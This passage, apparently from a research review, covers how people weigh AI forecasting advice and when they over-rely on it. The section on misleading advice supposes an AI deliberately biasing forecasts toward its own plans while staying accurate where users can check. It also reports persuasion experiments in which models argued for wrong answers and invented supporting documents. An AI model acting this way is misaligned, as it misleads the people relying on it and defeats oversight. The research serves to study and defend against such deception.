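The same revisions in the city game look much larger when averaged another way. Liu and Sinchaisri fitted a single weight to all the revisions for each source and got 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for each of the other two. This method counts large disagreements more heavily, so the higher figures mean that people moved a larger fraction of the way toward the advice when it was far from their own forecast. These figures are probably the better guide to accuracy, because large disagreements also matter most for squared error, but they are imprecise. The 95% interval for the city's AI runs from 0.42 to 0.79.

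Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had taken the midpoint of the two AI recommendations they saw. In some rounds, one recommendation was as far above the true answer as the other was below it, so the midpoint was exactly right. Participants did not know this, and their final forecasts missed by 24.9 units on average because they kept some weight on their own first forecasts and did not always weigh the two recommendations equally. In comparable rounds where the errors in the two recommendations did not cancel out, the midpoint would have missed by 25.0 units, while participants missed by 30.3.

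People also have to obtain advice before they can weigh it. In another part of the game, participants could see the personal AI's forecast only if they typed a code within a few seconds. With a four-character code, they obtained the forecast in 51% of rounds, and 20 of the 69 participants never obtained it in any of the ten rounds that required a code. In those rounds, these 20 in effect had a weight of advice of zero for the AI's forecast, however much they might have trusted it.

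Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured influence without dividing by each person's own distance from the advice. They asked 400 South Korean employees to split a hypothetical pension among eleven products. They then randomly showed each person one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and let them revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios carried over into people's final choices. Most participants (81%) changed their allocations, and those who did made about half of the suggested adjustment. Adding a short written rationale made no detectable difference. Because no single allocation was correct, the experiment shows how far people moved but not whether they should have moved further.

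An average weight can also be one that few people actually use. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, family doctors ignored an algorithm's advice completely in 29% of their responses, although the average weight they gave it was 0.54, close to an even split between its estimate and their own.

### Machine forecasts in a geopolitical tournament

People gave the machine's forecast the least weight in the setting closest to real forecasting. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) followed unpaid volunteers for about seven months on SAGE, a platform with questions on subjects such as the exchange rate of the South Korean won. Every volunteer could see a chart of past values, and a randomly chosen group also saw a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that projects a series forward from its own history.

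Volunteers did not record a forecast before seeing the machine's, so the researchers estimated one from the group that never saw it. If people mix a machine forecast with the view they would otherwise have held, their forecasts should move closer to the machine's and to each other. From these two effects, the researchers estimated that people gave an average weight of 0.86 to their own view and 0.14 to the machine's. The variance of the forecasts was 0.073 without the machine's forecast and 0.052 with it, which alone would imply a similar weight of about 0.84 on people's own views.

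The researchers identified skilled forecasters by their accuracy on 126 separate questions. These forecasters gave the machine more weight than the others did, roughly 0.15 compared with 0.07 with other factors held constant, and were better at seeing when it would help. They increased its weight by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which it improved relative to human forecasters. Less skilled forecasters increased it by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

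Abeliuk and colleagues defend people's reliance on their own views, although giving the machine's forecast a weight of 0.14 looks far too low when even an equally accurate machine's forecast should get one half. ARIMA did worse than people on some questions, and in the researchers' simulations, giving its forecasts more weight did more harm on those questions than good on the rest.

The error formula shows how such a low weight could be right. People and machine were extrapolating from the same chart, so they probably made similar errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9 and the machine's typical error is a tenth larger than the person's, the machine's forecast should get a weight of only 0.04. The SAGE result is therefore a poor guide to how people would or should weigh forecasts from a language model that is much more accurate than they are or that draws on documents they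 have not read.

### Advice that agrees and advice that contradicts

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 people were shown 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then classified each person as "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers. Because the AI gave no number, the weight of advice can't be calculated, but the revisions can still be compared with the truth. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants were on the right side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before the advice and 66.2% after it, which closed about 30% of the accuracy gap between them and the AI. They did not change their answer in 78.6% of cases.

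People barely changed a confident belief when the AI's verdict agreed with it, but changed it a lot when the verdict contradicted it. Those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less moved, on average, from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI disagreed. People who were just on the other side of 50% from the AI moved by about 8 percentage points.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a very different pattern. The AI's verdict was "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not, so that verdict should multiply the odds by 2.75. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the participant's, this would move a participant from 45% to 69%, but from 2.5% to only 6.6%. By this standard, participants reacted too little when they were unsure and too much when they were sure. The strong reaction may still have been sensible,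 since people who stated 2.5% were probably less reliable than that number implies. The lack of reaction to agreement is harder to defend. On the same assumptions, a participant at 70% who learns that the AI agrees should go up to about 87%, yet participants above 62% hardly moved.

On SAGE, by contrast, people gave the machine more weight when it confirmed their view. The two findings are compatible because Abeliuk and colleagues counted a forecast as confirming if it was in the same direction as the group's own view and at least as extreme. A confirming forecast therefore gave people a more extreme number to move towards, which the age-guessing AI never did. In the SAGE regressions, as in the other two experiments, people also moved more when the disagreement was larger.

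### Too little weight on good advice, too much on bad

People who give advice a low weight on average can still overweight it in some cases. In the experiments behind *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026), participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm, and sometimes had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had this information. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they had the extra information and not closely enough when they didn't. This habit raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

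The error formula shows why giving the AI the same weight on every question reduces accuracy. Suppose that half of all questions are like the earlier example, with a best weight of 0.89. On the other half, inside knowledge reduces the person's typical error from 1 to 0.3, while the AI's error and the correlation stay the same, so the best weight falls to 0.18. A person who switches between these two weights has a mean squared error of 0.16 overall. The best constant weight, 0.75, gives 0.21, which is nearly a third higher. Knowing which kind of question one is facing matters much more than using the exact weights, since a person who copied the AI on the first kind and ignored it on the second would have a mean squared error of 0.17.

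People therefore underweight good advice and overweight bad advice, and one habit can cause both mistakes. The age-guessing results fit this account. Participants stopped responding to the AI at almost the same levels of confidence whether its verdict was right or wrong, which suggests they could not tell its good verdicts from its bad ones. Deliberately misleading advice is a harder test than the ordinary errors in those results.

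People may also misjudge how much their own errors have in common with the AI's. Kovach and colleagues describe earlier research by Agarwal and colleagues on radiologists who received AI readings of X-rays. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and the model that best fitted their behaviour was one in which they treated its reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. In the worked example, ignoring the correlation would lower the chosen weight from 0.89 to 0.80 and raise the error only from 0.240 to 0.248. Underrating the AI's accuracy raises the error far more. A person who assumes independent errors and chooses a weight of 0.4 is acting as if the AI's mean squared error were one and a half times their own, when in the example it is a quarter of their own.

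### Feedback on the AI's accuracy

Telling people how accurate an AI is does not necessarily stop them from underrating it. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and did better than most people, and repeated its success rates for each age group with every verdict. These participants revised their answers in much the same way as the others, and their final accuracy was not significantly different. At the end, they estimated the AI's accuracy at 68%, compared with 67% among those who had not been told.

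Seeing the AI succeed and fail has more effect, but slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten questions each on grammar, travel planning and the content of pictures. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. On each question, participants gave their own answer or used the AI's. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

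These estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The researchers calculated the required change from each person's earlier statements about how much a single success or failure would change their mind. For example, someone who starts at 60%, and holds that belief as firmly as if it were based on ten past results, should move to 63.6% after one more success. Moving half as far would take them only to 61.8%.

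People used the AI more when they thought it was accurate, and less when they were confident in themselves. Their opinion of the AI also carried over between tasks. An estimate of the AI's accuracy that was 10 points higher at the end of one task led to an estimate about 3 points higher at the start of the next, even though the AI's accuracy in one task did not predict its accuracy in another. Similarly, a forecaster who has seen an assistant do well on elections might give it too much weight on exchange rates.

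The average half-step again combines very different reactions. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. Among those that did change, the average response was 0.95 of the Bayesian step. The researchers warn that the 0.95 figure does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention, because it covers only estimates that visibly changed. Rounding may also explain some of the unchanged estimates, since few people would move a slider from 60 to 61.8.

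Forecasters usually get slower feedback than this because they have to wait for events to happen. Questions on SAGE stayed open for 53 days on average. People gave the machine more weight when its past record was better, but an improvement of one standard deviation in that record added only about 2 percentage points.

Telling people what an algorithm takes into account may help more than telling them how often it is right. In the product-demand experiments, showing participants which information the algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25%. A further intervention, which encouraged them to depart from the algorithm only when their private information gave them a reason to, instead of averaging its forecast with their own, reduced it by 34%. Kovach and colleagues' informed participants also learned that the AI used only the photograph, but they too had only the photograph, so this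 gave them no reason to trust the AI more on some faces than on others. By contrast, if the bus director knows that the AI's traffic records end before a new school opened, she has a reason to depart from its forecasts for the roads around the school and to follow them elsewhere.

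## What misleading advice does to forecasts

A forecaster often doesn't know in advance where an assistant will go wrong and has to judge the advice on its merits. How well that works depends on why the advice is wrong. The assistant may make random errors, it may give a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, or somebody may have trained or instructed it to mislead.

### How an error reaches the final forecast

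An error in the advice passes into the final forecast in proportion to the weight of advice. Suppose the AI misreads a table and puts the chance that the complaints will end within a month 20 percentage points too high. If the director gives its forecast a weight of 0.4, her own forecast will be 8 points higher than it would have been with accurate advice. Random errors like this one are too high on some questions and too low on others, so they make individual forecasts worse without biasing the whole set in one direction. She could catch some of them by comparing the AI's figure with a base rate, or by asking the question again in different words, since a random error often changes from one answer to the next.

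An error does more damage when it is well argued, because the forecaster gives the advice more weight. If the AI backs its figure with a fluent account of how passengers adapted in other cities, the director might move 80% of the way to it, and the same mistake would shift her forecast by 16 points. Asking again won't help if the model repeats the same faulty reasoning. But she can check the argument for contradictions and for sources that don't support it.

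A deliberately misleading adviser chooses which questions to get wrong and in which direction. An AI trained to get its plans approved might underestimate complaints every time. If a hundred directors consulted it and each gave its forecast a weight of 0.4, the average of their forecasts would still be 8 points off, because the errors would all lie in the same direction. The AI could also forecast accurately wherever its users could check. The director might notice that its errors always favoured its own plans, but only after seeing many outcomes. She might notice sooner if she had another source that the AI could not influence. The noisy assistant in the GPT-4 Turbo experiment was a milder case, since it had no instructions to push users towards any particular outcome.

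### Measures that expose copying

Two rates together distinguish a judge who checks advice from one who copies it. The rate of correct self-reliance is how often the judge keeps their first forecast when it was better than the advice. Failing to keep it is overreliance. The rate of correct switching is how often the judge adopts the advice when it was better, and failing to adopt it is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, similarly defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling, so surveys of people's trust in an assistant can't measure it.

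In this invented example, two judges each disagree with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions. For each judge, the AI is right on 70 questions and the judge's first answer is right on the other 30.

| Judge | Switches when the AI is right | Keeps own answer when it is right | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 70 of 70 (100%) | 0 of 30 (0%) | 70 |
| Checker | 49 of 70 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 70 |

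The copier and the checker are equally accurate, but the copier switches just as often to bad advice as to good, while the checker switches to 70% of the good advice and only 30% of the bad. If the AI were right on only 40 of the 100 questions, the copier would get 40 right, and if it were right on 90, the copier would get 90 right. The checker would get 70 right in both cases. These figures assume that the checker's two rates stay the same, which is unlikely if somebody designs the bad advice to look good.

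Probability forecasts make the rates harder to measure. Suppose the director says 30%, the AI says 70%, and the true chance is 35%. Her forecast is much better, but 35% of the time the event will happen and the AI will get the better Brier score. Keeping her own forecast would then look like a mistake. Such mislabeling makes good judges look less discerning than they are. Forecasters also tend to move only part of the way toward the advice instead of adopting it. A natural substitute for the rates is therefore to compare the average weight forecasters give to advice that was better than their own forecast with the average weight they give to worse advice.

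Measuring both rates also requires a forecast made before the advice, since someone who agrees with wrong advice may already have been wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) shows this in an education task. When an AI gave the wrong label, tutors were wrong in 66% of cases and lay participants in about 76%. People who saw no AI suggestion also got some of these cases wrong, though significantly fewer, so the AI caused only part of the error.

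### A quiz with truthful and deceptive persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested deliberate deception on a mixture of quiz and forecasting questions. Philipp Schoenegger, who led the GPT-4 Turbo experiment, was one of the lead authors. The researchers gave 888 people ten two-option questions. 180 people worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024). For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz-takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They could win £10 for accuracy, and the human persuaders could earn money by succeeding. The model was instructed to pretend that it was always guiding its partner to the correct answer.

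Eighteen of the 54 questions were forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would have risen by a given day. The others were trivia questions and questions with an invented wrong answer, such as whether the first person on the Moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. Nobody could yet know the answers to the forecasting questions, so the researchers used the trend of the previous two weeks as a stand-in and counted persuasion against it as deceptive. The trend was right on 14 of the 18 questions. On the other four, the persuasion counted as deceptive would have pushed people towards the truth.

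| Condition | Correct answers with truthful persuasion | Correct answers with deceptive persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Deceptive conversations with Claude lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and truthful ones raised it by about 12. Quiz-takers gave no first answers, but we can roughly estimate the rates of correct self-reliance and correct switching from the group that worked alone if we assume that nobody moved away from the advice. Out of every 70.2 people who would have been right alone, 55.1 were still right after deceptive advice from Claude, so correct self-reliance was about 78%. Out of every 29.8 who would have been wrong alone, truthful advice corrected 12.2, so correct switching was about 41%. The corresponding figures for human persuaders were 89% and 26%.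 Claude's greater persuasiveness therefore led people to correct more of their mistakes and also to abandon more of their right answers.

Occasional deception would barely show in average accuracy. If Claude had misled people on one question in twenty, their accuracy would have been about 81%, far above the 70% they achieved alone, and even at four questions in ten it would have been slightly above 70%. People would probably also be less suspicious of an assistant that rarely misled them, so each piece of deceptive advice could do more damage than in this experiment, where half of the advice was deceptive.

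The experiment has clear weaknesses as evidence about forecasting. Its averages combine all three kinds of question, and several of the forecasting questions had nearly certain answers, such as whether Mike Johnson would still be Speaker of the House. People also chose between two answers instead of giving probabilities, so a deceptive argument that lowered someone's confidence in an answer from 90% to 60% would not have changed the accuracy figures.

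Asking an adviser for evidence is of little use if the adviser can invent it. In one conversation, a quiz-taker asked Claude which historical documents supported its false claim that Luther was the first name of the man who began the German Reformation. Claude replied with details of a monastery register and early letters. Claude also used words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" more than the human persuaders did. Liu and colleagues found that this partly accounted for its advantage, but they advise caution because they only counted words.

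People became harder to fool as the quiz went on. Claude got people to comply more often than human persuaders did, by about 13 points on the first question, but this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. People followed deceptive advice less often over time but kept following truthful advice at a stable rate, so they were becoming more selective, not just more resistant to advice. Those who had already resisted one of Claude's deceptive attempts were less likely to comply later. This change may have occurred because a false claim about a familiar fact can expose a deceptive adviser immediately, but forecasters rarely get such quick warnings.

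A follow-up used another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about conspiracy theories and finance. Truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 8.3 points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 17.5.

Users' opinions of an assistant are no better than its average accuracy as a warning of misleading advice. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. A version without safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it. People also rated the AI more positively, and trusted AI more afterwards, when it had argued for the conspiracy than when it had argued against it. Later systems are more persuasive than the one in the quiz. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers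 And World Championship Debaters* describes experiments with 18,978 conversations in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, even when the experts had researched the issues in advance and could win £1,000.

### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

An assistant's explanations can do harm without any intention to mislead. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true or false. The task was fact-checking rather than forecasting, but the researchers knew the answers, so they could separate good advice from bad. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group of 16 saw each claim with an explanation from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which reached the right verdict 78% of the time.

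The explanations raised overall accuracy from 59% to 74%, which closed almost four-fifths of the gap between unaided people and the model. When the explanation was right, people who saw it were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for unaided people on the same claims. When the explanation was wrong, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for unaided people. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, which suggests they did not notice a difference.

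By the same estimate used for the quiz, correct self-reliance was about 71% and correct switching about 67%. People were therefore more willing to accept help from these explanations than from Claude in the quiz, and somewhat more willing to give up a right answer. The setting may explain the difference, since the quiz-takers knew their partner might be unhelpful and most of them already knew many of the answers.

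Readers who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 called a claim false and then gave details that supported it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment that gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. People agreed less often with wrong answers if the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation, for instance, said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and then gave population figures that came to about half. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. On average, explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong.

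### Sources and arguments on both sides

Both experiments also tested other ways of presenting the advice. The table shows how each one affected the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| Change in what people saw | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for both sides instead of one explanation | 35% → 56% | 87% → 73% | Si and colleagues |
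| Wikipedia passages instead of an explanation | 35% → 54% | 87% → 79% | Si and colleagues |
| Wikipedia passages added to an explanation | 35% → 43% | 87% → 87% | Si and colleagues |
| Source links added to a bare answer | 22% → 32% | 67% → 73% | Kim and colleagues |
| Source links added to an explanation | 17% → 23% | 78% → 80% | Kim and colleagues |

Showing readers arguments on both sides reduced overreliance, but it also made them worse at using good advice. On these figures, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and readers behaved the same way, this would lower their accuracy from about 82% to 71%. A judge might still accept that loss of accuracy on a question where deception would be especially harmful. The method also worked partly because GPT-3.5 was weak. In about a quarter of their comments, readers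 said that both arguments supported the same answer, so GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the other side. A stronger model would fail less often, and readers would have fewer clues of this kind.

Source links were the only change that clearly helped in both columns. They made people less likely to follow Theta's wrong answers and more likely to accept its right ones, although people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate, which an assistant built to mislead might not provide. Accuracy was so low when Theta was wrong because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. People who read the Wikipedia passages also did better than people working alone, whether GPT-3.5 was right or wrong, but reading them took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for an explanation. People who saw an explanation as well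 lost most of the protection that the passages gave.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also suggests that explanations built around evidence reduce the risk in fact-checking, because readers can see whether the model has taken something out of context. It warns that models stronger than those tested may produce misleading explanations that are more persuasive. In forecasting, sources can support only part of the argument. The director could check that complaints ended within a month in five other cities, but she could not look up whether the same will happen in hers.

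### First forecasts and track records

Asking people to forecast before they see the advice is necessary for measuring overreliance, but whether it prevents overreliance is less certain. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier research in which people followed wrong advice less often if they had made their own decision first. In its own experiment, which was not about forecasting, the AI explained why its choice was better than an alternative the person might have preferred. People in that experiment followed the AI's wrong suggestions about as often whether or not they had decided first.

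In the city-manager game by Liu and Sinchaisri, all participants made their own forecast before seeing two AI recommendations, and they still gave that first forecast about 35% of the weight afterwards. No group saw the advice straight away, so the game can't show whether forecasting first made any difference. If forecasting first does make people hold on to their own view, it will reduce the influence of good advice as much as that of bad advice. Lowering the weight of advice from 0.4 to 0.2, for example, halves the effect of both a misleading 20-point error and an equally large correction.

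Showing people the model's record made little difference in the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues. A good record would also be poor protection against an assistant that misleads only on rare and important questions, because an assistant that deceived its users on one question in fifty could still have an excellent record.

### A second assistant

A second assistant helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two assistants have the same mean squared error and the correlation between their errors is r, averaging their forecasts multiplies that error by (1 + r) ÷ 2. Averaging therefore halves the mean squared error when the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only a tenth when the correlation is 0.8. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper about correlated errors in AI forecasts, points out that research on AI forecasting has focused on accuracy and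 neglected this correlation. Two assistants that agree because they learned from similar data could easily give the director false confidence.

A second suggestion from the same model is an even weaker remedy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. The tasks included reading comprehension, science questions and spotting deception, but no forecasting. On the questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's main answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was right. Xu and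 colleagues call this overreliance, but accuracy did not fall on the questions the model got wrong, so the results are stronger evidence that people failed to catch the model's mistakes than that its suggestions misled them.

The researchers also tried splitting each question into parts and sending people the parts on which the model was unsure. This helped with some tasks but not at all with detecting deception. The model divided up the subject of a conversation, such as gardening, so none of the questions it sent people were about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An assistant that chooses what its judge checks can leave out the most important question, even without any attempt to deceive.

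An honest second adviser may also have reason to distort its advice. Liu and Sinchaisri analyse an adviser who expects the judge to consult another AI with a known bias, and so leans in the opposite direction. If the right answer is 500 and the other AI will recommend 600, the adviser can recommend 400, so that the midpoint is correct. In some rounds of their game, the errors in the two recommendations cancelled out in this way. Participants' average error was lower in those rounds, but the difference is statistically unclear (the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5). The strategy backfires if the judge never consults the other AI, because the only advice she sees is deliberately wrong.

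### Feedback

Feedback could in principle improve both rates, because it can teach people when to trust an assistant, not just how much. People grew more resistant to deception during the persuasion quiz, which is encouraging for that reason, although the quiz did not compare people who received feedback with people who didn't. Forecasters could get earlier feedback if some of their questions resolved within days, such as whether a share price will rise by Friday. They would learn about the assistant's random errors, and perhaps about the kinds of argument it tends to get wrong, but much less about deliberate deception, because a misleading assistant could forecast honestly on every question that resolved soon.

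## Which forecasters gain from an assistant

Most experiments on AI assistance report one average effect across all users, which can make it hard to see that some people's forecasts got worse. In an invented example, 100 people have an unaided error of 0.20 and an AI has an error of 0.12. When these people can consult the AI, they use it in different ways.

| How people use the AI | Number of people | Assisted error | Remaining gap |
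|---|---|---|---|
| Copy its forecast | 60 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Ask it to confirm a guess | 25 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Reason with it | 15 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Everyone | 100 | 0.139 | 0.019 |

On average, these people close 76% of the prediction gap and finish slightly behind the AI, but no individual gets that result. Sixty match the AI, fifteen beat it, and twenty-five would have done better without it. The average can also improve without anyone getting better at catching the AI's mistakes. If the twenty-five learned to copy the AI, the group's error would fall to 0.114 and the group would beat the AI.

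### Three styles in a Polymarket pilot

A similar split appeared in the July 2026 pilot, which had 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and the other fourteen each had one of four language models. The benchmark was Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on future events.

When the researchers looked at individuals instead of teams, they found that people who had a model fell into three groups by accuracy. Most either deferred to the model and were about as accurate as it was, or used it to support a guess they had already made and did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned back and forth with the model, and their forecasts were at least as accurate as the market's.

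The bus director could use her assistant in any of these ways. She puts the chance that complaints will end within a month at 30%, and the assistant would answer 70% to a neutral question. If she copies it, her forecast becomes 70%. If she instead asks it why passengers will stay angry, it will probably find reasons, and she may drop to 15%. If the true chance is 70%, that drop would almost double the part of her expected Brier score that depends on her forecast, (f − p)², from 0.16 to 0.30. To reason with the assistant, she would tell it about the new school missing from its traffic records, ask what evidence would change its forecast, and use the answers to revise her own.

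In the pilot, the people who sought confirmation did worse than the model, but they may not have done worse than they would have alone. We don't know how accurate these particular people would have been without AI, because the twelve teams without it show only how accurate unaided people were on average.

According to the researchers, the people who reasoned with the model stood out for their perspective-taking (the ability to see a matter from someone else's position), intellectual humility and curiosity. Neither their raw cognitive ability nor the benchmark scores of the models they used distinguished them. The finding on cognitive ability is compatible with the GPT-4 Turbo experiment, which did not find that skilled forecasters gained more or less than others. But the pilot is weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter, because it spread four models over fourteen teams, an average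 of only three or four teams per model.

### Whether the style produces the accuracy

The researchers identified the styles afterwards and did not assign anyone to one, so the pilot can't show that an organisation should teach its forecasters to reason with the model.

If knowledge of the results influenced the sorting, luck could produce much of the difference. For example, 42 equally skilled people, the number in the assisted teams, might each have an expected Brier score of 0.15. Over a limited set of questions, luck might typically move a person's average by 0.04 in either direction. The luckiest third would then score about 0.11 and the unluckiest third about 0.19. Someone who looked for an explanation in the luckiest people's conversations would probably find one, even though those people were no more skilled than the rest.

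Knowledge of the subject is another possible explanation. Somebody who follows oil markets can argue with a model about oil, while somebody who doesn't can only accept or reject its forecast. People who reason back and forth with a model may therefore be the ones who already know something useful. Teaching people without that knowledge to do the same could even make them less accurate, if it led them to abandon a good forecast.

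Curious people may look up more information, and humble people may avoid extreme probabilities, however they use a model. Since these people were the ones who reasoned with the model, the pilot also can't separate the effect of that style of use from the effect of their traits.

The effective sample is also smaller than 42 people, because team-mates' forecasts are not independent. Team-mates shared a model and probably influenced one another. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the 42 people would provide as much information about the average error as 21 independent forecasters.

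The pilot also included 30 people who used a model that withheld its forecasts. This group comes closer to testing whether a style can be taught, because they couldn't copy the model's forecasts. But they came from a separate pool, so any difference in accuracy might be due to the people rather than the model. Withholding forecasts also hurts people who would have done best by copying them.

The researchers call their results preliminary but statistically robust. They are preparing a preregistered replication, which does not seem to have appeared yet. Preregistration would set the rules for sorting people in advance. To show that the style itself improves forecasts, the replication would also need to train a randomly chosen half of the participants in that style and score everyone on new questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* draws the modest lesson from the pilot that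 evaluations should treat the form of interaction as a variable.

### Skill alone and skill with an AI

A much larger dataset supports the idea that working well with an AI is partly a separate skill, though it includes no forecasting questions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyses 11,008 answers that 667 people gave to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People first worked alone and then with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B.

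People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. GPT-4o alone got 71% right and Llama 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. GPT-4o alone scored 32 points higher than Llama alone, but it raised people's accuracy by only 8 points more, and that difference could be due to chance. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

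The researchers then estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. The two estimates together predicted answers clearly better than a single ability did. The highest correlation they found between the two abilities was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.79. Even at 0.79, solo ability would account for only 62% of the variation in ability with an AI (0.79²). An organisation that gave its assistants to its best unaided forecasters would probably choose well, but it would miss some people who are unusually good with an AI.

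The weakest people gained most, partly because people who already get most questions right have little room to improve. The AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong by about 59%, although the strong still finished ahead. Neither model had a clearly negative expected effect on any of the 667 people, but there was some harm, spread across questions. With GPT-4o, people went from right to wrong on about 9% of questions and from wrong to right on 29%.

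Riedl and Weidmann also scored people's messages for signs that the writer was thinking about what the AI knew and needed to be told. People with higher scores were better at working with the AI but no better at working alone, which matches the pilot's result on perspective-taking. The AI also gave better replies when a person's score was higher than usual for them. This matters for teaching because a fixed trait can't explain changes within one person. However, the reason could be that people write more thoughtful messages about questions they already half understand.

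People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which shows that they were not simply copying its answers. But these questions differ from forecasts, because someone solving a physics problem can check each step and may recognise the right answer when it comes up in the conversation, while a forecaster cannot recognise the right answer that way.

Forecasting may therefore have more in common with a second dataset the researchers analysed, from a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues. Its 1,621 participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Those who had help saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not talk to it. Nearly all of their gains came from following the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than unaided people. They achieved 21% to 38% of the gain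 available to someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or themselves.

People in that study varied in how willing they were to defer to the AI, and in some tasks this varied nearly as much as their judgement did. Forecasters who defer readily will rank high only if the assistant is reliable, so a good record with one assistant is weak evidence of how well someone would supervise another.

### Comparing pairs with the better partner

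In the best-known meta-analysis in this field, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with AI systems older than today's chatbots. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, unlike many of the studies in their later review of generative AI.

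This average also combines opposite results. Pairs beat both the person alone and the AI alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the better partner, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Pairs also lost accuracy on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, but not on tasks such as writing, where they create something. Forecasting is much more like deciding, and the best AI systems now forecast better than ordinary people, so these results predict that most assisted forecasters will do worse than the AI alone.

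In one experiment in the meta-analysis, by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which closed 78% of the gap between them and the AI but still left them less accurate than the AI alone.

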